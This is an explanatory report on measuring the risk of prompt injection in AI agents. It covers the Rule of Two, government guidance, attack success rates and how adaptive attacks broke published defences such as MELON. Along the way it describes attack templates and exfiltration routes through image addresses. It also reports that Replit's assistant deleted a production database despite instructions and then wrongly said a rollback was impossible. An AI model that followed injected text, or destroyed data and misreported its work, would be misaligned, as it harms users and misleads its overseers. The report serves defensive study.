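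Willison prefers this to products that try to detect injections. Vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Such a filter would score well on a risk metric because it would make every attack path twenty times less likely to succeed. But if each email has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

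Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Help Net Security describes the rule as a budget and says that it and the trifecta dominate practitioners' thinking. The rule's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm that sends nothing out, such as deleting files on an injected instruction.

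Meta's example is an agent that manages email. Without A, it reads messages only from trusted senders, so a stranger's injection never reaches the model. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no sensitive data. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. All three designs stop the same attack, so the developer can choose the one that inconveniences the user least.

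For the booking company, A is hard to give up because customers write to the agent. Removing C means closing every route out, and Willison warns that an agent has almost limitless ways to communicate. The developer would need the sandbox, the email list, the output filter and limits on the browser. B looks easiest to remove. The developer could handle support mail in a session that can see only the sender's bookings, and use a separate session with full database access that never reads outside text. The two sessions would also need separate long-term memories, or an instruction saved by the first could reach the second.

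These rules are only as strong as the control that removes the property. A trusted sender's account can be hacked, and Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it. In the illustrative figures, the record limit still failed one time in ten, so it made the theft much less likely but not impossible.

The Rule of Two also doesn't cover some of the harms in the OpenClaw case. The mistaken cancellation of paid bookings involves no untrusted input, so an agent with only B and C could still cancel them. The resource-heavy database query arrives through a web page and uses the database, but it changes no data and sends nothing out, so an agent with only A and B could arguably still take the booking platform offline. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious results of prompt injection and lists agent mistakes among the threats it doesn't cover. The company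 would still need the query timeout and the read-only account.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

Government advice also starts with what an agent can reach. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

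According to the guidance, organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It describes strict adherence to least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) as critical. It also recommends putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

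One of its scenarios shows why access comes first. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments. Narrower privileges would limit the damage from any compromised tool, including tools added later, without the company having to secure every tool the agent might use.

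ASD's ACSC and its partners do not name a measure in their guidance. They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't explain how to combine several ways of causing the same harm. Parts of their advice fit each measure. Their warning that every component widens the attack surface suggests counting all the attack vectors, as does their instruction to put controls wherever information enters or leaves. But least privilege often applies to a step that several attack paths share, where the choice of measure matters little.

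Reversibility and containment mostly reduce an attack's impact. If the booking company can restore cancelled bookings from a backup within an hour, the attack is still as likely to work, so the easiest path, the sum and the at-least-one probability all stay the same. Only a measure that multiplies probability by loss, such as expected loss, shows the benefit. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* gives similar advice without a formula. It recommends ranking agents by how far damage could spread, then starting the fixes by narrowing permissions and removing access that is no longer needed.

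## Do attackers take the easiest path or try them all?

Suppose someone attacks the booking agent once, with one email and one route out. An attacker who knows which route works best has a 10% chance of stealing the records, which is the easiest-path score. One who picks a route at random has an 8% chance on average. The easiest-path score is therefore the highest risk the company can face from a single attempt. It becomes a minimum if the attacker sends a separate email for each route, because the other routes raise the chance of a theft, in this case to the 22.2% calculated earlier.

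The choice of measure depends partly on how attackers behave, and many will try more than the easiest path but not every path. An attacker who tries the email route, then the image address, and gives up if both fail has a 17.2% chance of success.

Differences between attackers matter as much as persistence. Three customers who each try a different route expose the company to the same 22.2% as one customer who tries all three. A company could therefore face close to its total exposure even if nobody made a second attempt. But if all three customers copied the same method from one another, closing the other two routes would not reduce the company's risk.

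Attackers also generally avoid unreliable exploits (code or techniques that take advantage of a vulnerability), because a failure can alert the victim or crash the target, as Holm and Rodhe note in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (2020). Suppose the booking company notices and blocks the attacker after half of all failed attempts. An attacker who plans to try all three routes, starting with the best, then has a 14.8% chance of success instead of 22.2%. Alerts therefore reduce total exposure when the attacker tries the routes one at a time, even though they don't change the likelihood that a single attack succeeds. They help much less against a single email that tells the model to try every route in one turn.

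### A cyber exercise with 34 successful attacks

Most of the evidence about attackers' habits comes from conventional computer systems. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) tested 18 ways of turning the CVSS scores of a system's separate vulnerabilities into a single system score. Some of these metrics use only the most severe vulnerability, and others use them all. The study compared the metrics with how long each of 34 successful attacks took in an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. The data came from network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers.

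Metrics that used more of the CVSS data tracked the attack times better. Holm and colleagues conclude that models built on the weakest link alone are less promising than models that consider every vulnerability. This is unusually direct evidence for measuring total exposure, since they compared both kinds of metric with the same real attacks.

This evidence is also weak, because none of the metrics did well. According to the study, CVSS data alone does not accurately portray how long a compromise takes, and Holm and Rodhe's later summary reports no strong correlation for any of the metrics. With 34 attacks, a simple correlation must reach roughly 0.34 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so some of the differences among the 18 metrics could easily be due to chance.

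Even if the difference is real, the attackers may not have tried many paths. A machine with many vulnerabilities is probably neglected, and Holm and Rodhe also guess that machines with high total scores lack other protections. An attacker would compromise such a machine quickly even by trying only one path.

The most severe vulnerability is a poor measure of the easiest path. CVSS severity reflects potential damage as well as ease of attack. And when machines have hundreds of vulnerabilities each, as in Holm and Rodhe's test network, the worst one will often score near the top of the scale, so the metric does little to distinguish between machines. An easiest-path score built from measured likelihoods might have done better.

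The exercise setting probably favoured the metrics that measure total exposure. Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues point out in *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk* (2020) that players in hacking competitions have plenty of motivation to keep attacking one target until time runs out, while real attackers may quickly give up and look for an easier one. Players also commonly find new flaws and write exploits for them, which is rare among real attackers. The researchers make an exception for well-organised groups that pursue a particular victim, whose motivation may resemble that of professional testers. The 2012 result therefore applies more to determined attackers than to opportunists.

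### What happens when a machine tries everything

In Holm and Rodhe's own experiment with an indiscriminate attacker, 185 of 5,839 valid exploit attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. They scanned 1,179 machines in a cyber range, an isolated network for such experiments, and matched the reported vulnerabilities with ready-made exploits from Metasploit, a popular collection. Their software then ran the exploits automatically over eight days.

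The team tested 194 exploits. Only 37 ever worked, and four of those produced 99 of the 185 successes. A reported vulnerability is therefore often not a working attack path, and a total that assigned every one a high likelihood would badly overstate exposure. Because a few exploits produced most of the successes, the risk from the easiest path is also likely to be closer to the total than the number of vulnerabilities suggests.

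The 3.2% would not hold for every attacker. The researchers left most exploit settings at their defaults, as popular automated attack tools do, and someone with more skill and patience could have made more of the exploits work.

### Which flaws attackers use in practice

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, studied attacks outside the laboratory using a method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. They compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar controls to see which warning signs were more common among the exploited ones. The warning signs were a high CVSS score, a published demonstration of the attack, and inclusion in an exploit kit, a package of ready-made exploits that criminals trade.

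In Holm and Rodhe's summary of the results, patching by CVSS score reduced risk by about 4%, no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. Patching vulnerabilities that had a published demonstration reduced it by up to 45%, and patching those that appeared in an exploit kit reduced it by up to 80%.

Di Tizio and colleagues, who include Allodi and Massacci, give a lower figure for the kits. They say that patching the hundred or so vulnerabilities in exploit kits would remove 40% of attempted attacks, while the severity rule would remove only 4% despite covering more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The 80% and 40% figures may differ because Holm and Rodhe describe a share of the exploited vulnerabilities, while Di Tizio and colleagues describe a share of the attacks. By either measure, patching the kit vulnerabilities is far more effective than following the severity rule. *My Software has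 a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), an earlier version of the work, compares the benefit of patching them to that of wearing a seat belt, which doesn't guarantee survival.

Attackers concentrate on a small set of flaws, and their existing tools are a better guide to which ones than rated severity is. This counts against any measure of total exposure that gives weight to thousands of flaws nobody uses. But a single attacker can still try several paths, because an exploit kit contains several exploits and trying them all takes little more effort than trying one. If a total is the right measure for such an attacker, it should cover only the few paths that are already easy.

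### Attackers who avoid effort

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, offer an explanation for this crowding. They model "mass attackers", who go after large numbers of systems and don't much care which ones they get. Building an exploit has a high initial cost, while running it again costs almost nothing. Its reach shrinks as people patch their systems, so at some point a new exploit becomes worth the work. The attacker postpones it as long as

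C / (rN) > δ / (λ + δ) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

Here C is the cost of building the new exploit, r is the revenue from one compromised system, and N is the number of systems with any known vulnerability. The attacker's existing exploits reach a share θ₁ of those systems, and adding the new exploit would raise the share to θ₂. Finally, λ is the rate of patching, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income.

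If the new vulnerability is in the same version of the same software, it exists on the same machines, so θ₂ equals θ₁ and the right side is zero. Any cost C above zero is then a reason to wait, so the model predicts one exploit per software version. If C is zero, the attacker has no reason to wait and exploits everything, which the researchers say is what most security practice assumes.

To test the predictions, Allodi and colleagues used about two million records from the security firm Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar systems and found that, in all four categories of software, the second attack most often targeted the same vulnerability as the first. About 20% of pairs used the same exploit even when the attacks came 1,000 days apart. The results for servers were mixed, because pairs of attacks on two vulnerabilities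 in the same version were about as common as pairs on different versions.

The clear exception was Internet Explorer, where attackers did use a single pair of vulnerabilities in the same version. One exploit was essentially the other with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so the additional path took almost no work to build. That fits the model well, though the researchers found this explanation only after looking into the anomaly.

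This is the best evidence here for the easiest-path view, but the model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. In the data, which the team collected in 2013, a series of attacks can't be tied to one person, so the data show how attackers behave as a group, not how many things any one of them tried on a given target. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern. Di Tizio and colleagues also quote a general warning that such records may capture unskilled attackers being caught and miss skilled ones getting through.

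### A second route or a second victim

The model describes attackers who have many possible victims and so don't need to try every route on each one. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents like the booking company's, and an attacker tries the email route on all of them. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, this would result in about 100 thefts. Trying the image route on the remaining 900 companies would add about 72, while trying the email route on 1,000 new companies would add about 100 without requiring a new attack.

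As long as attackers have fresh targets, they do better by trying the easiest path on many companies than by trying every path on one, so the easiest path describes well what each company faces. A competitor who wants this particular company's customers has no fresh targets, and so has reason to try the image if the email fails.

### Recorded attacks on agents

OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security draws on vulnerability records, vendor advisories and breach reports. According to Help Net Security, many attacks of the past year went through something the agent trusted, often a component from another supplier. In March 2026, altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, were online for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. In another case, the publisher of a tool that connects agents to email released fifteen harmless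 versions before adding one line that sent data out.

Coding tools had a different problem, in which the safeguard became part of the attack. A flaw in Cursor meant that a list of pre-approved commands made an attack easier, because the tool ran those commands without asking. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's output could change the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain the agent. A team that adds a control may therefore also have to add a path to the attack tree.

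None of these attacks needed the support inbox, where every path in the booking company's tree starts. A compromised package would reach the company through an ordinary update.

The LiteLLM case looks like the work of an attacker who avoids effort, since one compromised supplier can give access to thousands of systems. But incident records don't settle how attackers choose, because they usually describe only the path that worked. Someone who got in at the first attempt and someone who failed on three other routes first may leave the same entry. The variety of routes across incidents doesn't show that attackers try several either, because different systems have different easiest paths. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need logs of failed attempts on the same agent, similar to those from Holm and colleagues' exercise.

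Advisory counts are even weaker evidence of what attackers do. The workflow platform n8n has 57 advisories and the coding agent Roo-Code has 11, but more people may be looking for flaws in n8n, or its maintainers may be more willing to publish them. Coding agents also make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, so they would appear often in its data even if attackers had no preference for them. A private company's support agent may have no public advisories.

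### If another attempt costs almost nothing

A second attack path on an agent can take much less work to prepare than a second exploit for ordinary software. Once an email has redirected the booking agent's model, the attacker may need only a different sentence to use another route out. This is close to the Internet Explorer exception, so the evidence that attackers stick to one exploit supports the easiest-path measure less strongly for agents, even if every attacker is human.

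The effect of cost is easy to see with invented numbers. If the customer records are worth $1,000 to an attacker, an attempt by email is worth $100 on average, by image $80 and by shell $60. An attacker who knows these values tries a route only if it is worth more than the attempt costs:

| Cost of each attempt | Routes worth trying | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | Email | 10% |
| $70 | Email, image | 17.2% |
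| $5 | Email, image, shell | 22.2% |

The agent is the same in every row, but as attempts get cheaper, the attacker goes from taking only the easiest path to trying them all. The at-least-one probability then describes the company's risk better than the easiest path does.

AI could reduce the effort that attacks require, but running an attack, as opposed to preparing one, took little effort long before language models could help. Holm and Rodhe's software made more than 700 attempts a day with exploits that people had already written, and Allodi and colleagues treat the effort of keeping an old exploit working as negligible. Their mass attackers still used few exploits, because building new ones took most of the effort. AI therefore pushes attackers towards trying every path only to the extent that it also makes new paths easier to find and build.

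The LiteLLM attack shows that attackers can now automate much of this work. Help Net Security attributes it to an autonomous program called hackerbot-claw, which exploited misconfigured software repositories in February, then in March used a security company's compromised setup to get the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The program carried out these stages across different organisations with no human direction after launch. The account doesn't include what the program cost to build or how often it failed, so it is evidence that the program was autonomous but doesn't show how thorough it was.

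Cheaper attacks could also mean more victims. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a tenth, an attacker can spend the savings on attacking nine more companies instead of trying more routes into the first. Total exposure becomes the better measure when attackers run out of new targets or want one particular company. In the second case, AI may matter most for attackers who previously lacked the time or skill to keep going. A company that holds something a specific person wants should probably plan for an attacker who tries every route, regardless of what the records from 2013 suggest about everyone else.

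Detection still limits such an attacker. Sending a hundred emails may be nearly free, but if each failed attempt could get the attacker blocked, the later emails may never reach the agent.

### Accidents don't choose a path

All of these arguments depend on somebody choosing a path, and in an accident nobody does. In 2025, with no attacker involved, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also generated thousands of fictional records and wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible.

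An attacker who learns that one route works best can use it every time. A model's mistakes, however, depend on which tasks come up, so each kind of mistake adds to the risk in proportion to how often it occurs. Fixing the third most common kind prevents harm even if the most common kind remains.

Suppose the booking agent carries out 100 maintenance tasks a year on the customer database. It deletes the wrong records in 0.2% of tasks, edits the wrong records in 0.1%, and sends notices to the wrong customers in another 0.1%. (These rates are invented, and the calculation treats tasks as independent, with at most one mistake in each.) Wrong deletions alone give an 18% chance of at least one accident during the year, and all three mistakes together give 33%. If the company eliminates the misdirected notices, the overall chance falls to 26%, but a score based only on the most common mistake would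 not change.

Within a single accident, such as the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings, the steps still combine as an AND, but the OR changes. Taking the highest value at an OR makes sense for an attacker who will pick the best alternative, but that reason doesn't apply when the alternatives are different ways for a model to go wrong.

Adding up losses also works better for accidents than for theft. A second mistaken cancellation usually affects different customers, unlike a second theft of the same records, so the company should count both cancellations in full.

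OWASP argues that containing failures like Replit's and containing attackers are the same job, because an injected instruction would do damage through the same permissions as the accident. This is true of controls that limit permissions, since read-only database access stops both faulty and malicious deletions. But a detector for injected text does not reduce the model's own mistakes, and a team that ranks its controls only by the attacks they stop will overlook this difference between the two controls.

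## Can the likelihoods be measured, and do vectors fail together?

Most of the likelihoods in the examples so far were invented. A real team has to estimate them from experts' ratings or test attacks. Ratings are often good enough to find the easiest path but not to add up exposure. Test attacks produce measured likelihoods, but developers often publish only a single average, which gives neither the easiest path nor the total exposure. The total also depends on how often several vectors succeed together, which can't be worked out from their separate likelihoods.

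### Ratings can be ranked but not added

Low, moderate and high are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined. Suppose agent A has one High vector and one Low, while agent B has two Moderate ones. If a team codes the levels as 1, 2 and 4, A totals 5 and B totals 4. If it codes them as 1, 3 and 4, A still totals 5 but B totals 6. Both codes keep the levels in order, so the ratings alone don't determine which agent is more exposed.

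The easiest path doesn't have this problem, because A's highest rating is High and B's is Moderate whatever numbers we assign to those words. This is a good reason for MATRA to take the highest and lowest ratings instead of adding them.

A team can still compare some totals. One agent's total is at least as large as another's under every code if it has at least as many vectors rated High, at least as many rated Moderate or above, and at least as many overall. By this test, the sandbox lowered OpenClaw's total by moving the curl route from High to Low, but the ratings don't determine by how much.

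A risk matrix that multiplies a likelihood rating by an impact rating can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a Moderate likelihood (rated 2) is 10% to 50%, a High likelihood (rated 3) is anything above that, and a Moderate loss (rated 2) is $10,000 to $100,000. A leak with a 49% likelihood and a $90,000 loss scores 2 × 2 = 4, while a leak with a 51% likelihood and an $11,000 loss scores 3 × 2 = 6. Their expected losses are $44,100 and $5,610, so the matrix ranks the second leak higher even though its expected loss is about an eighth of the first's. Louis Anthony Cox made this criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and argued that matrices do worst when likelier events are less harmful. An agent that often makes small mistakes and rarely leaks a whole database would fit that pattern.

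### What an attack success rate averages over

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that succeed. It usually averages over scenarios, attack texts, and repeated runs of the same text, since a model can respond differently each time. Two agents with the same rate can therefore have very different easiest paths. Suppose testers try ten texts on each of two agents and both have a rate of 10%. On the first agent, one text always works and the others never do. On the second, every text works a tenth of the time. An attacker who knows the best text succeeds every time against the first agent and one time in ten against the second.

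A large public competition shows how much the choice of average matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email, and gave the attacker one place to plant text. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final reply.

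Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%, the highest. But attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and against Gemini in all 37. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but less than three times when measured by scenarios.

The two figures for Opus 4.5 also suggest that its weaknesses were concentrated. It faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of some 324 per scenario. If people had spread the attempts evenly and each had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, or roughly 30, compared with the actual 13. People did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. A company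 needs to know whether its own agent resembles the easier or the harder scenarios, which it can't learn from the overall rate.

The rate per attempt is also a poor estimate of how often an attacker succeeds with a text that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. For that attacker, the likelihood is therefore nearer 50% than 0.5%, and an easiest-path score should use the higher figure.

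The measured likelihood also depends on what counts as success. About a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the concealment test, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A theft harms the booking company even if the agent mentions it afterwards. On the other hand, the competitors could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a customer writing to a support address would know much less.

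### Attackers who adapt

Testers often reuse a fixed list of known attacks. This shows how a defence handles those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes on 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get around a model's rules).

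They used four kinds of attack, three of them automated. One follows the model's internal gradients, one trains a language model to write better attacks, and one repeatedly rewords the most promising texts. Each automated attack tries texts, scores the results and uses the scores to improve the next round. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work and allowed a large computing budget.

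Most defences fell to more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero:

- Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose sight of it. Success rates rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95%.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injections. The rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- PIGuard, a separate program that looks for injected text, held out better than the other detectors but still let through 71%.

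The attack on a defence called MELON shows how attackers adapt. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from hidden text, so MELON blocks it. A search given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time. When given full details, the search soon found texts instructing the model to ignore the hidden instruction if it is only summarising. The harmful call then appears only in the first run, and the success rate rises to 95%.

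A 96% success rate from a search is closer to the share of scenarios that an attacker can eventually break than to the share of single emails that would work, because the search gets many tries at each scenario and learns from them. A customer who emails the booking company gets no score back. But OpenClaw is open source, so the customer could set up a similar agent, practise on it, and send the company only the finished text. How well that text works depends on how closely the practice agent matches the real one.

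Suppose it matches well, and the likelihood of redirecting the booking agent's model is 96% instead of 20%. With the earlier likelihoods of 50%, 40% and 30% for email, the image address and the shell, the likelihood of the easiest path rises from 10% to 48%. The chance that one email succeeds by at least one route rises from 15.8% to about 76%. The three routes keep the same ranking because they all need the redirection. A bad estimate for that step therefore has little effect on which route out a team chooses to close, but it can badly mislead the team about whether the agent is safe to use.

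The team could instead stop estimating that step. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Taken literally, this means a likelihood of 1, which gives the booking agent scores of 50% and 79%. These are close to the figures for an attacker who adapts, and the team can get them without running any injection tests.

Applying it to every attacker would be too cautious, though. Nasr and colleagues say detectors can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A rate measured with fixed attacks is a fair estimate for people who copy known texts but a poor one for a competitor who wants one company's customers. The work on mass attackers suggests the copiers may be the majority.

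### From one attempt to a hundred

Under the at-least-one formula, a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 independent attempts. Several published results give both a single-attempt rate and a rate for repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives later results for GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat takes figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the developer's report on the model's tests. The last column below shows the repeated-attempt rate we would expect from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

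| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |

Repetition helps the attacker a great deal in every row, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are easier to break than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts break only 43% of the scenarios, and no number of attempts can break more than half. Whenever likelihoods vary between scenarios, applying the formula to their average overestimates how many will break, because further attempts add little in scenarios that have already broken or that almost never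 break.

An attacker who learns between emails can do better than the formula predicts, even if one who keeps sending the same text does worse. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so the attackers did not run out of ideas. For several models, the line steepened after thousands of attempts, possibly because someone had found a strategy that worked in many places.

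A company therefore needs results measured at several numbers of attempts, which are not always available. VentureBeat's comparison of documents from spring 2026 found that Anthropic published rates for repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta offered a 97-task test for its open models, without repeated attempts.

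### Robust models and unfamiliar tests

The best recent models resist these attacks much better than the ones in the 2025 studies. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, according to Schneier. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker of such results. They range from 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

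Because the range is so wide, the choice of model can matter more than any control on a single way out. If changing models cut the booking company's likelihood of redirection from 20% to 2%, every path would become a tenth as likely, similar to the effect of the record limit.

It is harder to know whether a benchmark's 2% applies to a particular agent. Anthropic also ran its own evaluation with its safeguards turned off and the models reasoning at length before acting. Attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5, 2.0% against Opus 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the three in Anthropic's evaluation but the highest on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a team that chose a model from either result alone could choose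 the wrong one for its agent.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, so the rate they achieve could be higher.

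Low rates may also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, scoring too well for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker in response. This fits the lesson from Nasr and colleagues, since a list of attacks becomes a less useful measure once developers have prepared their models for it.

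### The mean and the worst run

Most published results cover a model in a standard test, but Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested one complete agent, NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. They defined 22 "threat snapshots", each a specific way to attack the agent with a specific goal. For each snapshot, they prepared 21 attack texts and ran each five times, for a total of 105 runs per snapshot. They used a metric to score each run from 0 to 1 and reported the mean and maximum for each snapshot.

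In the indirect attacks, the team inserted its text straight into the agent's search results, as if the search had found a malicious page. The team therefore didn't have to make a page that the search would return, but an analyst scoring the whole path still has to estimate the chance that the search returns such a page.

The mean score for indirect attacks was 0.38 after the agent first summarised its sources, but fell to 0.17 in the final report because later stages removed some of the injected material. Attacks still succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 snapshots, including one where the aim was to make the agent refuse its task. That snapshot had a very low mean, so a team that looked only at means would probably have dismissed it.

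The maximum has the opposite fault. Nineteen snapshots succeeded, and the maximum gives almost no help in deciding which to fix first, because a snapshot that works once in 105 runs has the same maximum as one that works every time. More testing can raise the maximum but never lower it.

The team also added an instruction telling the agent's last stage not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic, and retested a few snapshots. The mean fell by about half, while every maximum stayed at 1, so the two metrics lead to opposite conclusions about whether the instruction works. It probably helps against an attacker who gets one try, but less against a persistent one. If the likelihood of success fell from 40% to 20%, for instance, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would fall only from 99% to 89%.

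The scores are partly ordinal. For many snapshots, a language model judge gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. In one snapshot, the attack is meant to make the agent's report include an image address carrying the user's details, much like the booking agent's image route. The judge gives 1 if the agent fills in the details and 0.5 if it includes the address without them. Averaging these scores treats two harmless links as being as bad as one leak, so an average of 0.5 could mean that half the runs leaked the details or that none did.

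Judging errors affect the maximum more. In a sample of 99 reports, the judge's scores matched the human labels exactly in 76.8% of cases and were higher in 9.1%, usually by half a point. Even if the judge wrongly gave full marks in 1% of runs, the chance of at least one false success in 105 runs would be about 65%.

A more useful figure for the easiest path would be the success rate of the best single attack text. Weak texts don't lower it as they do the mean, and one lucky run can't determine it. But five runs per text are too few to estimate it well. If all 21 texts really worked 20% of the time, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one succeeded in three or more of its five runs, and so appeared to work at least 60% of the time. A team can correct for this by picking the best text, running it again, say 50 times, and reporting only the new result.

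### Four vectors and one model

In the illustrative figures, each of OpenClaw's four ways out worked 10% of the time with all three controls in place. The chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on how the vectors are related, as the table shows.

| How the vectors are related | At least one succeeds | All four succeed | At least one succeeds after closing one vector |
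|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeed together | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half of each likelihood comes from a shared weakness | 23% | 5% | 19% |
| Independent | 34.4% | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Never succeed together | 40% | 0% | 30% |

In the second row, a single weakness opens all four vectors 5% of the time. Otherwise, each vector has an independent chance of about 5.3% of opening, which brings its overall likelihood to 10%.

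The more the vectors depend on a shared weakness, the closer the probability of at least one success comes to the easiest path's probability, and the less the company gains by closing vectors one at a time. Dependence makes at least one success less likely but several at once far more likely. If the four vectors lead to four different databases, a shared weakness can expose all of them in one day.

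Attack vectors against an agent are probably dependent, because text from every channel reaches the same model. If the model tends to obey a certain style of instruction, that style may work in any channel where the attacker can plant it.

The competition offers some support for this. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that used nearly the same text. In the largest group, attackers told the model that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Those scenarios differ in their tasks and in where the attacker's text appears. But the groups include only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the same template failed. The count also pools the nine models, so we can't take 21 of 41 as the share of scenarios where the template would work on any one agent.

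Other results suggest that each channel has its own weaknesses. The competition covered agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen, and the three most effective strategies for each type were mostly different. Only one strategy, chaining a harmful shell command to a harmless one, ranked in the top three for more than one type. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model's failure rates are low when attackers write to it directly and higher when attacks arrive through tools and outside content.

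Unequal rates rule out the first row of the table, in which every vector succeeds or fails together, but they don't establish independence. Every attack that works in the stronger channel might also work in the weaker one. The probability that at least one succeeds would then equal the weaker channel's likelihood.

To measure the dependence between channels, a team would need to try the same texts through each channel of the same agent and record which ones succeed where. The transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues did not measure this, because they moved attacks between models and kept the scenario the same. Suppose the booking company tries 200 texts, first in a support email and then on a web page, and 20 succeed in each channel. If the channels are independent, about two texts should succeed in both, and 38 of the 200 (19%) would succeed in at least one. If 18 succeed in both, only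 22 (11%) would succeed in at least one, and the second channel adds very little to the risk. The test takes 400 runs, fewer than the number in four snapshots of the NVIDIA study.

### A second model as a check

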